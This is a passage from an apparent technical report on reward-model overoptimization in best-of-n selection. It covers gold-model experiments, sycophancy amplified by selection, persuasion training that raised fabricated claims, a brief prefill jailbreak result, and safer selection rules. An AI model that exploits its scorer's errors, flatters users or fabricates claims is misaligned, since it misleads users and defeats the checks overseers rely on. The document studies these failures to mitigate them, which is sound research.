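The available measurements provide little evidence of heavy-tailed scores as Kwa and colleagues define them. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found in *Best-of-Tails* that tails varied widely between prompts, but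 they use a different definition, calling a tail heavy when many outputs score close to the maximum.

Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's own texts averaged 0.33. The chat model would write that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-n would practically never find it.

Thin-tailed scores suggest thin-tailed errors, but those errors may still depend on quality. Gao and colleagues saw true value fall under strong selection, which independent normal errors cannot cause. They mainly blamed extremal effects. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depended on quality, although they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

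More recent measurements support the view that a scorer's errors depend on whether the answer is correct. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six leading reward models to score 10,000 model-written answers to each of a set of math and programming problems. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers were often more widely spread. The example of the false emails has the same pattern, and selection there first helps and then hurts.

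Selection does not always do damage at small n. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The other six all involved writing code. In one of them, picking the program that a Starling 7B reward model scored highest out of 32 solved 16.5 percentage points fewer problems than picking one at random. Approximately normal scores, such as those Kwa and colleagues measured for Starling, therefore do not guarantee that selection is safe.

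The same study tested which measurements could predict where a limit on n would help. The spread of the top scores alone predicted this worse than chance. The accuracy of the top-ranked answers predicted it very well, but so did the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs. So the failures in this sample came mostly from scorers that were poor at the task overall, rather than from good scorers with a rare flaw.

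However, a test with 32 answers per question could easily miss a rare flaw. A trick that appears in one answer in 1,000 would show up among the 32 only about 3 percent of the time. For this reason, Gui, Shao and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

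## Measured overoptimization under best-of-n selection

Researchers need the true value of a very large number of outputs to find the point where more selection stops helping, and paying people to judge them all would cost too much. In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a model as the judge instead. Their design became the template for later measurements of overoptimization, the range in which more selection raises the score while the true value falls.

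### A model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these preferences. These proxies represented ordinary reward models, which learn from people.

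A policy with 1.2 billion parameters answered many kinds of requests. For each n, the gold model scored the one of n answers that the proxy rated highest. As n grew, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, while the gold model scored the tornado sentence −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Among 30,000, the proxy scored a description of a pothole highest, and the gold model also wrongly scored it above the sponge, at 0.55. Results for single questions are jagged like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

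### Where the curve peaks

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the average gold score under best-of-n:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

R is the gain over the base policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

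The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only as log n − (n−1)/n, so a modest change in α/2β greatly changes the n at which the peak occurs. The table lists that n for four illustrative values of α/2β.

| Peak distance (α/2β) | KL at the peak (nats) | n at the peak | n at which the gain is back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 | 147 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 25 | 22,000 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 147 | 24 million |
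| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 200 billion |

If the formula holds, then over a wide range of n past the optimum, selection still beats taking a single sample. The two largest numbers in the last column are extrapolations well beyond any experiment. However, the team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results of a new run with n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and peaked later. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size stayed close to chance until they had been trained on about 2,000 comparisons. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training it on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially.

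Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was also nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring, since a more capable policy might be expected to find the scorer's weaknesses sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

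Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also made the gold score rise and then fall. It increases KL divergence much faster than best-of-n, so the rise and fall happened at much larger distances, and a different formula, d(α − β log d), fitted the curve better. Most of the difference disappeared when the team compared the methods at equal proxy scores. In that comparison, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores early on but eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. Adding a KL penalty during training had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

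### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, starting from a simplified model. In their model, the true values of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the base policy picks answers without regard to value. A fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. After M comparisons, a policy within K nats of the base policy can then raise the average true value by at most

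σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part that involves K is the same limit as Mroueh's, and it has a short proof. As in the argument that conditional sampling is maximization with a cost, the average of any quantity f minus the KL divergence is largest for the base policy reweighted by e^f. This maximum equals the logarithm of the base policy's average of e^f, so every policy within K nats satisfies

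average of f ≤ K + log(base average of e^f).

Now let f be t times an answer's true value, measured from the average, for some positive number t. For a bell curve, the base average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit how much the policy can gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected value is the average. At most, the policy can find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2·log(2pM)) above average.

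A scorer trained on M comparisons therefore cannot make good use of much more than log(pM) nats of selection, so the useful number of samples in best-of-n grows at most in proportion to M. The actual limit could be much lower, because the scorer that Aouad and colleagues constructed to approach this bound is only guaranteed to benefit from about log(p√(2M)) nats. If a developer has 100,000 comparisons and one answer in 50 is relevant to a typical prompt, the useful limit on n could be anywhere from about 23 to about 11,000. Since p is also a stylized quantity that is hard to measure, the theory is better for describing how the limit grows than for setting it for a product.

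The model also doesn't explain why true value falls. Its ideal scorer gives each answer its expected true value given the data, much like the Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend. The answers it picks are on average as good as their scores, so extra selection at worst leaves the average true value unchanged. A falling gold score is a sign that the proxy scores some kinds of answer higher than the data justify.

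To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had a 4-billion-parameter policy write 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they looked for the n that gave the highest average gold score.

This peak gain grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation across ten dataset sizes, log M explained 99.0 percent, and √M explained 80 percent. The test did not distinguish between √(log M) and log M for this proxy, but it supported √(log M) for the two larger proxies when the labels were clean. The pattern also held when noise changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

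The formula worked even though the gold scores weren't bell-shaped. On all four prompts the team examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side. If the law is right, the amount of selection that can be applied before it does harm grows very slowly with extra data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 37 percent. A developer couldn't find the best n the way the experiment did, because that requires the gold scores.

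### Accuracy on questions with right answers

Exam questions and math problems need no gold model, because researchers can check the answers. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested best-of-n on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers, and a strong open reward model of the same size chose among them. As the number of samples increased from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward of the chosen answers kept rising.

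Despite the fall, best-of-n still beat a single sample. In the paper's main comparison, best-of-64 answered 52.5 percent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 44.1 percent for a single sample. On an easier science exam, it raised accuracy from 84.0 to 92.8 percent.

Selection also made the model safer in this experiment. Lin and Zhang used an attack that gets a model to comply with harmful requests by writing the first words of its reply for it. The attack succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against single samples and 34.3 percent against best-of-64. With a smaller policy and a weaker reward model, the success rate fell only from 67.8 to 65.9 percent, so most of the protection seems to depend on having a good reward model and a policy that generates safe replies for it to select.

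Yano and colleagues simulated best-of-n on 2,878 problem-model pairs, using 10,000 scored answers for each. As n grew, accuracy kept rising, leveled off or declined, depending on the setting. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues shows a rise followed by a decline to be inevitable for a broad class of inference-time methods.

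In their explanation, the beginning and end of the accuracy curve depend on different conditions. Going from one sample to two helps if the scorer ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time. At very large n, accuracy depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate among the highest scores. These conditions can occur in any combination, so accuracy can also fall at first and recover later.

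When scores follow bell curves like those in the earlier example of sound and false emails, Yano and colleagues estimate that incorrect answers catch up at about

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. The estimate is rough. For the email example it gives about 90 drafts, whereas the false drafts actually draw level at around 1,000.

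### Flattery and false claims

Accuracy and gold scores don't show which habits selection strengthens. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested whether best-of-n makes it worse in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They drew 32 replies per prompt from a version of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and chose among them with the reward model used to train Claude 2.

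The results were mixed. More selection made the model less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But selection with the same reward model worked better when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the start of each conversation it scored. Without that request, the reward model was therefore scoring some of the more truthful replies too low for them to be selected. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it.

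In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues instructed the model to agree with users' misconceptions, sampled 4,096 replies to each, and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. This reduced sycophancy overall, but for the most difficult misconceptions the selected reply was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time. A perfect scorer would have reduced that to about 25 percent, so in roughly half of these cases the reward model ranked a sycophantic reply above an available truthful one.

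The reward model also scored convincing sycophantic replies above plain corrections 95 percent of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic replies. The researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096, which evidently made the wrong answers quite persuasive, while the corrections gave no explanation. The reward model usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic replies still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

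*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) helps explain the mixed results. It proves that best-of-n changes the rate of any behavior by n times the covariance between the behavior and u^(n−1), where u is a reply's score quantile. This is because best-of-n multiplies each reply's probability by n·u^(n−1). Selection makes a behavior more common if it is overrepresented among the replies that get more weight, which are the highest-scoring ones when n is large.

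Suppose 20 percent of the lowest-scoring replies agree with the user's mistake, and the share rises steadily to 40 percent among the highest-scoring. A single reply then agrees 30 percent of the time, and a best-of-64 winner almost 40 percent. Further selection can barely raise the rate, because even the top replies agree only 40 percent of the time. If the policy almost always corrects the mistake, there are very few agreeing replies for selection to favor.

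Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models favor agreement. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. An average over all prompts, such as the one Sharma and colleagues reported, can therefore improve while a sizable minority of users get more sycophantic replies.

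Sycophancy in a finished model is weak evidence about selection by reward models, because it has other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through the training of three families of open models and found that the stage based on human preferences added little or none. In one family, the largest increase on one measure came from a later stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded automatically checkable answers.

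The email assistant's scorer predicts sales, so research on persuasion is more relevant to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that changes that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for shifting a simulated listener's beliefs. Over 100 training steps with a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

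That experiment used reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to fabricate more than it did before, whereas best-of-n can only select from what the model already writes. But the model was already inventing about one claim per game before that training. Best-of-n can multiply an output's probability only by a limited factor, which protects against rare faults but would do little against one this common.

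### Lost quality and catastrophe

The gold-model experiments measure a decline in average answer quality. When selection by the proxy favors a worse answer, the user gets a worse answer, but the experiments include no actions or later consequences. A falling gold-score curve is therefore not evidence that selection leads to disaster.

A rising average gold score is not evidence that selection is safe. Suppose selection introduced one disastrous answer in every 10,000, and the gold model correctly scored each one 10 standard deviations below average. The average gold score would fall by 0.001 standard deviations, which an experiment with 128 prompts could not realistically detect.

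The gold model would also have to give the disaster a low score. The gold model and the proxies in the 2022 experiment were all built on GPT-3, so they may share blind spots, and any error they share counts as quality. Gao and colleagues list such correlations as a reason their results might not carry over to real human judgments. Their setup also leaves out cases where human labelers fail to express what they want or choose answers that only look right.

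They also warn that the fitted curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the scorer, which theirs were too weak to do. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues tested a policy with 4 billion parameters, fewer than the larger of the two policies in the original experiment, so the newer curves do not show how a much stronger policy would behave.

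## Selection rules that stop short of the highest score

Best-of-n does the most harm when it keeps selecting for higher scores after they have stopped tracking true value, so one reply to the five-premise argument is to make the selector moderate as well as the policy. Software choosing among 64 sales emails could, for example, pick at random among the better ones or send the first that is good enough, rather than the one with the highest score.

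Such rules are meant to prevent overoptimization. Khalaf and colleagues call it inference-time reward hacking when a selection method, rather than training, causes it. They define the hacking threshold as the setting, such as a value of n, beyond which the average true value falls while the average score and the KL divergence keep rising.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/β). A large β makes the choice nearly uniform, and a β close to zero gives ordinary best-of-n. If the scores of 64 emails follow a bell curve and β is one standard deviation, the top-scoring email is picked about 10 percent of the time.

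Soft best-of-n hedges against small errors in the top scores, but not against large ones. If one of the 64 emails scores 10 standard deviations above average, its weight is about 22,000, while the other 63 have a combined weight of about 100, so soft best-of-n picks it more than 99 percent of the time.

To choose the setting, Khalaf and colleagues offer a procedure called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of outputs with known true values as well as scores. For best-of-n, it starts from the density ratio n·u^(n−1), where u is an output's score quantile. The ratio changes with n at the rate

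(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1),

which is positive above the quantile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 64, the dividing line is at about the 98.5th percentile. A slightly larger n moves probability from outputs below the line to outputs above it, and the best n is the one at which this exchange stops improving the average true value.

Khalaf and colleagues state that the average true value can change direction at most once as selection increases. For best-of-n, this is correct if true value itself changes direction at most once as the score rises, but they state it without that condition, which is too general. Suppose the only good emails are those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles by score and those in the top millionth. The chance of getting a good email is about 10 percent with one draft, 94 percent with 64, 1 percent with 10,000 and nearly 100 percent with 10 million. A procedure that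 looks for a turning point could therefore settle on the wrong one.

In one experiment, the scorer gave the exact true value for 95 percent of 60,000 responses to a summarization prompt, but in the top 5 percent it gave higher scores to responses with lower true value. With the best β, soft best-of-n achieved about 10 percent more true value than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. With trained reward models as scorers, soft best-of-n also reached the peak in true value and avoided the decline. Where a reward model disagreed with the true value throughout, the best setting was to ignore its scores.

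Results for robots are less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions, using predicted safety and task success. No single β was best on both measures for every type of scoring error, so the paper calls the benefit modest.

### A limit that applies to every rule

Some of the loss from a flawed scorer is unavoidable. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues study selection rules that use samples from the base policy and each sample's score and probability, but not its true value. They measure the scorer's quality by its root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs, ε. A rule's regret is the average true value of a better policy the designer would like to match, minus the rule's own average true value.

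How hard it is to match the better policy depends on its coverage coefficient C. For each output, we can divide its probability under the better policy by its probability under the base policy. C is the average of this ratio over outputs sampled from the better policy. If the better policy produces only the best 1 percent of the assistant's emails, in their usual proportions, C is 100.

The paper proves that for every selection rule and every attainable C of at least 16, the regret is at least ε√C/4 in some cases. This is possible because ε is an average over all outputs, so a scorer can have a small ε and still be badly wrong about a few. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. The scorer could be wrong by 0.5 about one email in 100 and right about all the others. If those emails could be either much better or much worse than their scores, the scores are the same either way, so the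 rule must do badly in one of the two cases. With C = 100, the regret in the worse case is at least 0.125, however many samples the rule draws.

Best-of-n can do much worse than this limit. Suppose the scorer overrates one draft in n, on average, by ε√n, just enough for it to outscore all the others, and scores the rest correctly. The scorer's mean squared error is still ε². A sample of n drafts contains at least one overrated draft about 63 percent of the time, and best-of-n then picks one. The average true value of its pick is therefore about 0.63·ε√n below that of a single draft. With ε = 0.05 and n = 100, the loss is about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

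This is also roughly the worst case. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the scorer's mean squared error on the selected outputs is at most nε². Huang and colleagues combine this limit with the chance of finding good outputs to bound the regret. One part of their bound shrinks roughly as C/n and the other grows as ε√n, so the second part dominates beyond some critical n. They prove that for any n there are scorers that cause a loss of order ε√n. They don't prove that every scorer fails in this way, and the critical n for a particular scorer depends on how rare its overrated outputs are.

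Even with the best choice of n, regret can be of order ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable regret is of order ε. If ε is 0.001, the first is about ten times the second, ignoring constants.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, multiplies each output's base probability by

max(0, (score − c)/β),

where the cutoff c makes the multipliers average 1. The rule never deliberately selects outputs that score below c, and above c the multiplier grows in a straight line. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, c is about 0.68 and the top output becomes about 6.3 times as likely.

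A program can apply the rule by rejection sampling. It scores n drafts and uses them to estimate c. It goes through the drafts one by one, accepts each with a probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest possible multiplier, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns a fresh draft.

The straight line comes from a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, where C is now the selected policy's own coverage coefficient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scorer's average error on that policy's outputs is at most ε√C. Keeping C small therefore limits the harm from the scorer's errors, whichever outputs they affect. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee, because KL divergence is insensitive to rare outputs.

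With the right β, the regret is at most a constant times the unavoidable ε√C. Drawing more samples does not weaken this guarantee, because no multiplier can exceed 1 plus the range of the scores divided by β.

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using up to 8,192 solutions per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single solution.

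| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented the harm that best-of-n did, but its gain was within the margin of error, so ignoring the scores would have worked about as well. With the two largest reward models, pessimism had no advantage. The comparison also favored pessimism, because it used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

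*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticizes the rule as too conservative in practice because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual. In the paper's tests, its own pessimistic version of best-of-n kept improving as n grew.

### Best-of-n judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average true value is often the wrong measure. People usually judge open-ended answers by comparing them, so they use the win rate, the chance that the selected output is truly better than a fresh one from the base policy. They measure the scorer's error by the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. Measured by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

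Best-of-n looks better when judged by win rate because win rate ignores how bad each loss is. An email that promises a nonexistent discount loses one comparison, just as a slightly dull email does. The rare, severe errors that cause best-of-n's extra regret in Huang and colleagues' analysis therefore hardly affect its win rate. That may be acceptable for judging a chatbot's everyday answers, but it makes the result much less reassuring about such errors.

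Too large an n hurts performance even when measured by win rate, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that keeps the top 1/M of the drafts by score and returns one of them at random. With 64 drafts and M = 16, it picks from the top four. As the number of drafts grows, the result approaches the base policy restricted to its top sixteenth, so the variant is in effect a quantilizer.

However many drafts it uses, the variant makes no output more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy. In the earlier example of false closing announcements, the variant with M = 16 sends one at most 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for best-of-1,000.

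Sriraman and Block prove that the variant's guarantee does not get worse as n grows. They give no experimental results, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice when people don't need this property. The possible loss from the scorer's errors grows in proportion to the chosen M.

### Adapting to the spread of the scores

Hsu and colleagues argue that the best rule varies from prompt to prompt. If few outputs score close to the maximum, the main risk is missing them, and exponential weights like those in soft best-of-n are better at picking them out. If many outputs score that high, favoring the very highest scores helps less, and the linear weights used in pessimism are safer.

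Their rule, Best-of-Tails, moves between the two. For a score s between 0 and 1, it gives a draft the weight

[1 + (α − 1)·s/β]^(1/(α−1)).

A draft's weight becomes an exponential function of its score as α approaches 1, and is a linear function at α = 2. With β = 0.1, a draft that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1. The factor falls to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

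Best-of-Tails sets α for each prompt from the highest √n scores. It uses the Hill estimator, which calculates how many times closer each of these scores is to the maximum than the first score below the group, then averages the logarithms of those ratios. A larger average moves α towards 2. In tests on math, multiple-choice questions and general instructions with up to 1,024 samples, the rule reached higher true values than pessimism and avoided best-of-n's decline at larger n.

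Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples. A more basic limitation is that it uses only the scores. An accurate scorer and one that badly overrates its highest-scoring outputs could give identical scores, and Best-of-Tails would choose the same α for both.

### Accepting the first output above a bar

The simplest rule, and the closest to a satisficer, is to draw outputs until one scores above a fixed bar. Suppose a fraction p of the base policy's outputs pass, and a particular passing output has base probability π. The program returns that output on the first draw with probability π, on the second with probability (1 − p)·π, and so on. The total is

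π·(1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = π/p.

Every passing output therefore becomes 1/p times as likely, which gives the KL divergence of log(1/p) mentioned earlier. A high threshold selects strongly, even though the program accepts the first output that meets it.

The table applies this to the false closing announcements, which make up one draft in 1,000 and always pass.

| Honest drafts that pass | Density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Accepted drafts that are false |
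|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 64 | 60 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 6.2 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 999 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

A fixed threshold also selects more strongly on difficult requests, because fewer outputs pass. It might reject only a few drafts of a routine email but nearly all drafts of one that has to win back an angry customer.

Setting a threshold also requires a scorer that can tell whether an output is good enough. Ordinary reward models learn only which of two outputs is better. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) trained a reward model on simulated choices that included the option to reject both outputs, so that a score above zero means "acceptable". They tested it by having a small language model continue movie reviews and using a separate sentiment model to determine which continuations were truly acceptable. Over 1,000 prompts,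 the reward model wrongly rated the selected continuation acceptable 104 times with one sample and 210 times with best-of-32, although average quality improved.

Checking for an acceptable output after 16 samples and again after 32, with a stricter bar, reduced false acceptances from 210 to 63. Average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The bar rose with the number of samples, from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32. Rho and Lee set it so that, on difficult prompts, the highest of n scores would clear the bar no more often than a single score would clear zero.

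Their method also allows the program to stop after 32 samples and return nothing. Without that option, a program given a request that the policy cannot fulfill would keep sampling until the scorer made a large enough mistake.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to combine several reward models, so that one model's mistake counts for less. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyze questions with two possible answers and normally distributed scores. If m equally good scorers have a correlation of η between any two, together they are worth

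m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten scorers are worth about 1.8 independent scorers, and no number of them is worth more than two.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies optimized against an ensemble of m members. If the members' errors average out to zero, the policy's true value falls short of the best achievable by an amount proportional to 1/√m. If they share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is best according to the biased average.

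Experiments have found such shared errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real cases of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model against a group of AI judges. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the group's reward kept rising. Because the experiment involved training, it shows that judges can share exploitable errors but not how soon best-of-n would find them.

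Tuning the weights can make an ensemble more useful. Wang and colleagues used four language models to score solutions to GSM8K problems, and tuned the weights on 200 problems with known answers. When a small Gemma model wrote the solutions, a single solution was right 43.7 percent of the time. Taking the highest-scoring solution raised this to 55.5 percent with equal weights and 62.8 percent with tuned ones. Soft selection with the tuned weights reached only 60.1 percent, so taking the highest score worked better once the scorer was good enough.

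### Choosing a setting without seeing the errors

Each of these rules has a setting that someone must choose, such as β, M or the threshold. The best β for pessimism depends on ε and C, which a designer usually doesn't know. HedgeTune and the method of Wang and colleagues both estimate good settings from a sample of outputs whose true values are known. This works only if the scorer's important errors appear in that sample.

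Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a trick that makes it outscore every honest email, and the scorer is otherwise accurate. A calibration set of 1,000 emails has about a 90 percent chance of containing no tricks, in which case the calibrated setting will be the strongest selection available. Gui, Shao and colleagues point out that standard tests of reward models have the same weakness.

A designer worried about such tricks could cap the density ratio instead. With M = 100, Sriraman and Block's variant would return this trick at most 1 percent of the time. But choosing the cap requires an estimate of how often the base policy produces tricks that nobody has found yet.

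## Selection with tests and proof checkers

Tests and proof checkers either accept an output or reject it, so an output can't be selected for having an extreme score, as overrated outputs are under the graded scorers discussed so far. A wrong output can still be selected through a false pass, in which the scorer accepts it.

### How false passes add up

Suppose a coding assistant writes programs until one passes the tests, and gives up after n attempts. On each attempt, let c be the chance of a correct program that passes and f the chance of a wrong program that passes. Any program that passes is then wrong with probability

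f / (c + f).

The attempts are independent, so this share is the same for the first attempt and the thousandth. Extra attempts don't make the accepted programs any worse. They do make it more likely that the assistant delivers something, and the chance that it delivers a wrong program is

f/(c + f) × [1 − (1 − c − f)^n].

The table compares a hard task, where c is 0.5 percent, with an easy one, where c is 20 percent. For both tasks, f is 1 percent.

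| Attempts allowed | Hard task: correct program | Hard task: wrong program | Easy task: correct program | Easy task: wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 16 | 7% | 14% | 93% | 4.7% |
| 64 | 21% | 41% | 95% | 4.8% |
| 256 | 33% | 65% | 95% | 4.8% |

On the hard task, a single attempt usually fails the tests, so the user learns that the assistant has no solution. With 256 attempts, at least one passes 98 percent of the time, and the user gets a wrong program 65 percent of the time. On the easy task, each attempt is just as likely to produce a wrong program that passes, but a correct program usually passes first. A test suite's false-pass rate therefore means little unless we compare it with how often the policy solves the task.

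Tests that reject correct programs increase the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the tests reject half of the correct programs on the hard task, c falls to 0.25 percent, and that share rises from 67 to 80 percent.

Stopping at the first program that passes also wastes information. In 256 attempts at the hard task, about four programs pass on average, and at least one of them is correct 72 percent of the time. A reviewer who could reliably tell which passing programs are correct would deliver a correct one 72 percent of the time, instead of 33 percent. Similarly, when several patches (proposed changes to existing software) pass the same tests, those tests can't help anyone choose between them, but a further check can.

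### Resampling against unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false passes on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python programming tasks. They used the original tests as the scorer and treated a program as correct if it also passed the much larger set of tests in its extended version, HumanEval+ or MBPP+. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

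Many wrong programs passed the original tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed were wrong. Some mistakes were simple. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed because no original test checked for this.

Weaker models had a larger share of false passes, as the formula predicts when c is small. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single program from GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. No number of samples could close that gap, because on any task, resampling doesn't change the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

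Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. Suppose a correct program has value 1 and a wrong one has value −L. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes the tests, and f the chance that it is wrong but passes. On a single task, the expected value has the same sign as c − L·f however many attempts are allowed. If computing is free, the assistant should therefore either keep trying until a program passes or not start. A limit on attempts then makes sense only when tasks differ and nobody knows in advance which are hard.

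Their appendix models this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. It solves easy tasks, 58 percent of the total, 87 percent of the time, and hard tasks 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and reject three-quarters of the wrong ones. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, which changes the odds for the next attempt:

| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Chance that the task is hard | Correct pass | False pass |
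|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

Let L be the harm from a wrong program divided by the value of a correct one. Another attempt is worthwhile only if a correct pass is more than L times as likely as a false one. The assistant should stop after two attempts if L = 1 and after one if L = 2. If L is more than about five, it shouldn't try at all.

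In the experiments, at a cost of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models the team plotted. At lower costs, the best limit was much higher for some models, whose false-pass rate rose slowly with further attempts. Newer, stronger models solve such tasks far more often, so these limits are out of date. But the same problem arises when a current model rarely solves the tasks it is given and the tests miss some of its mistakes.

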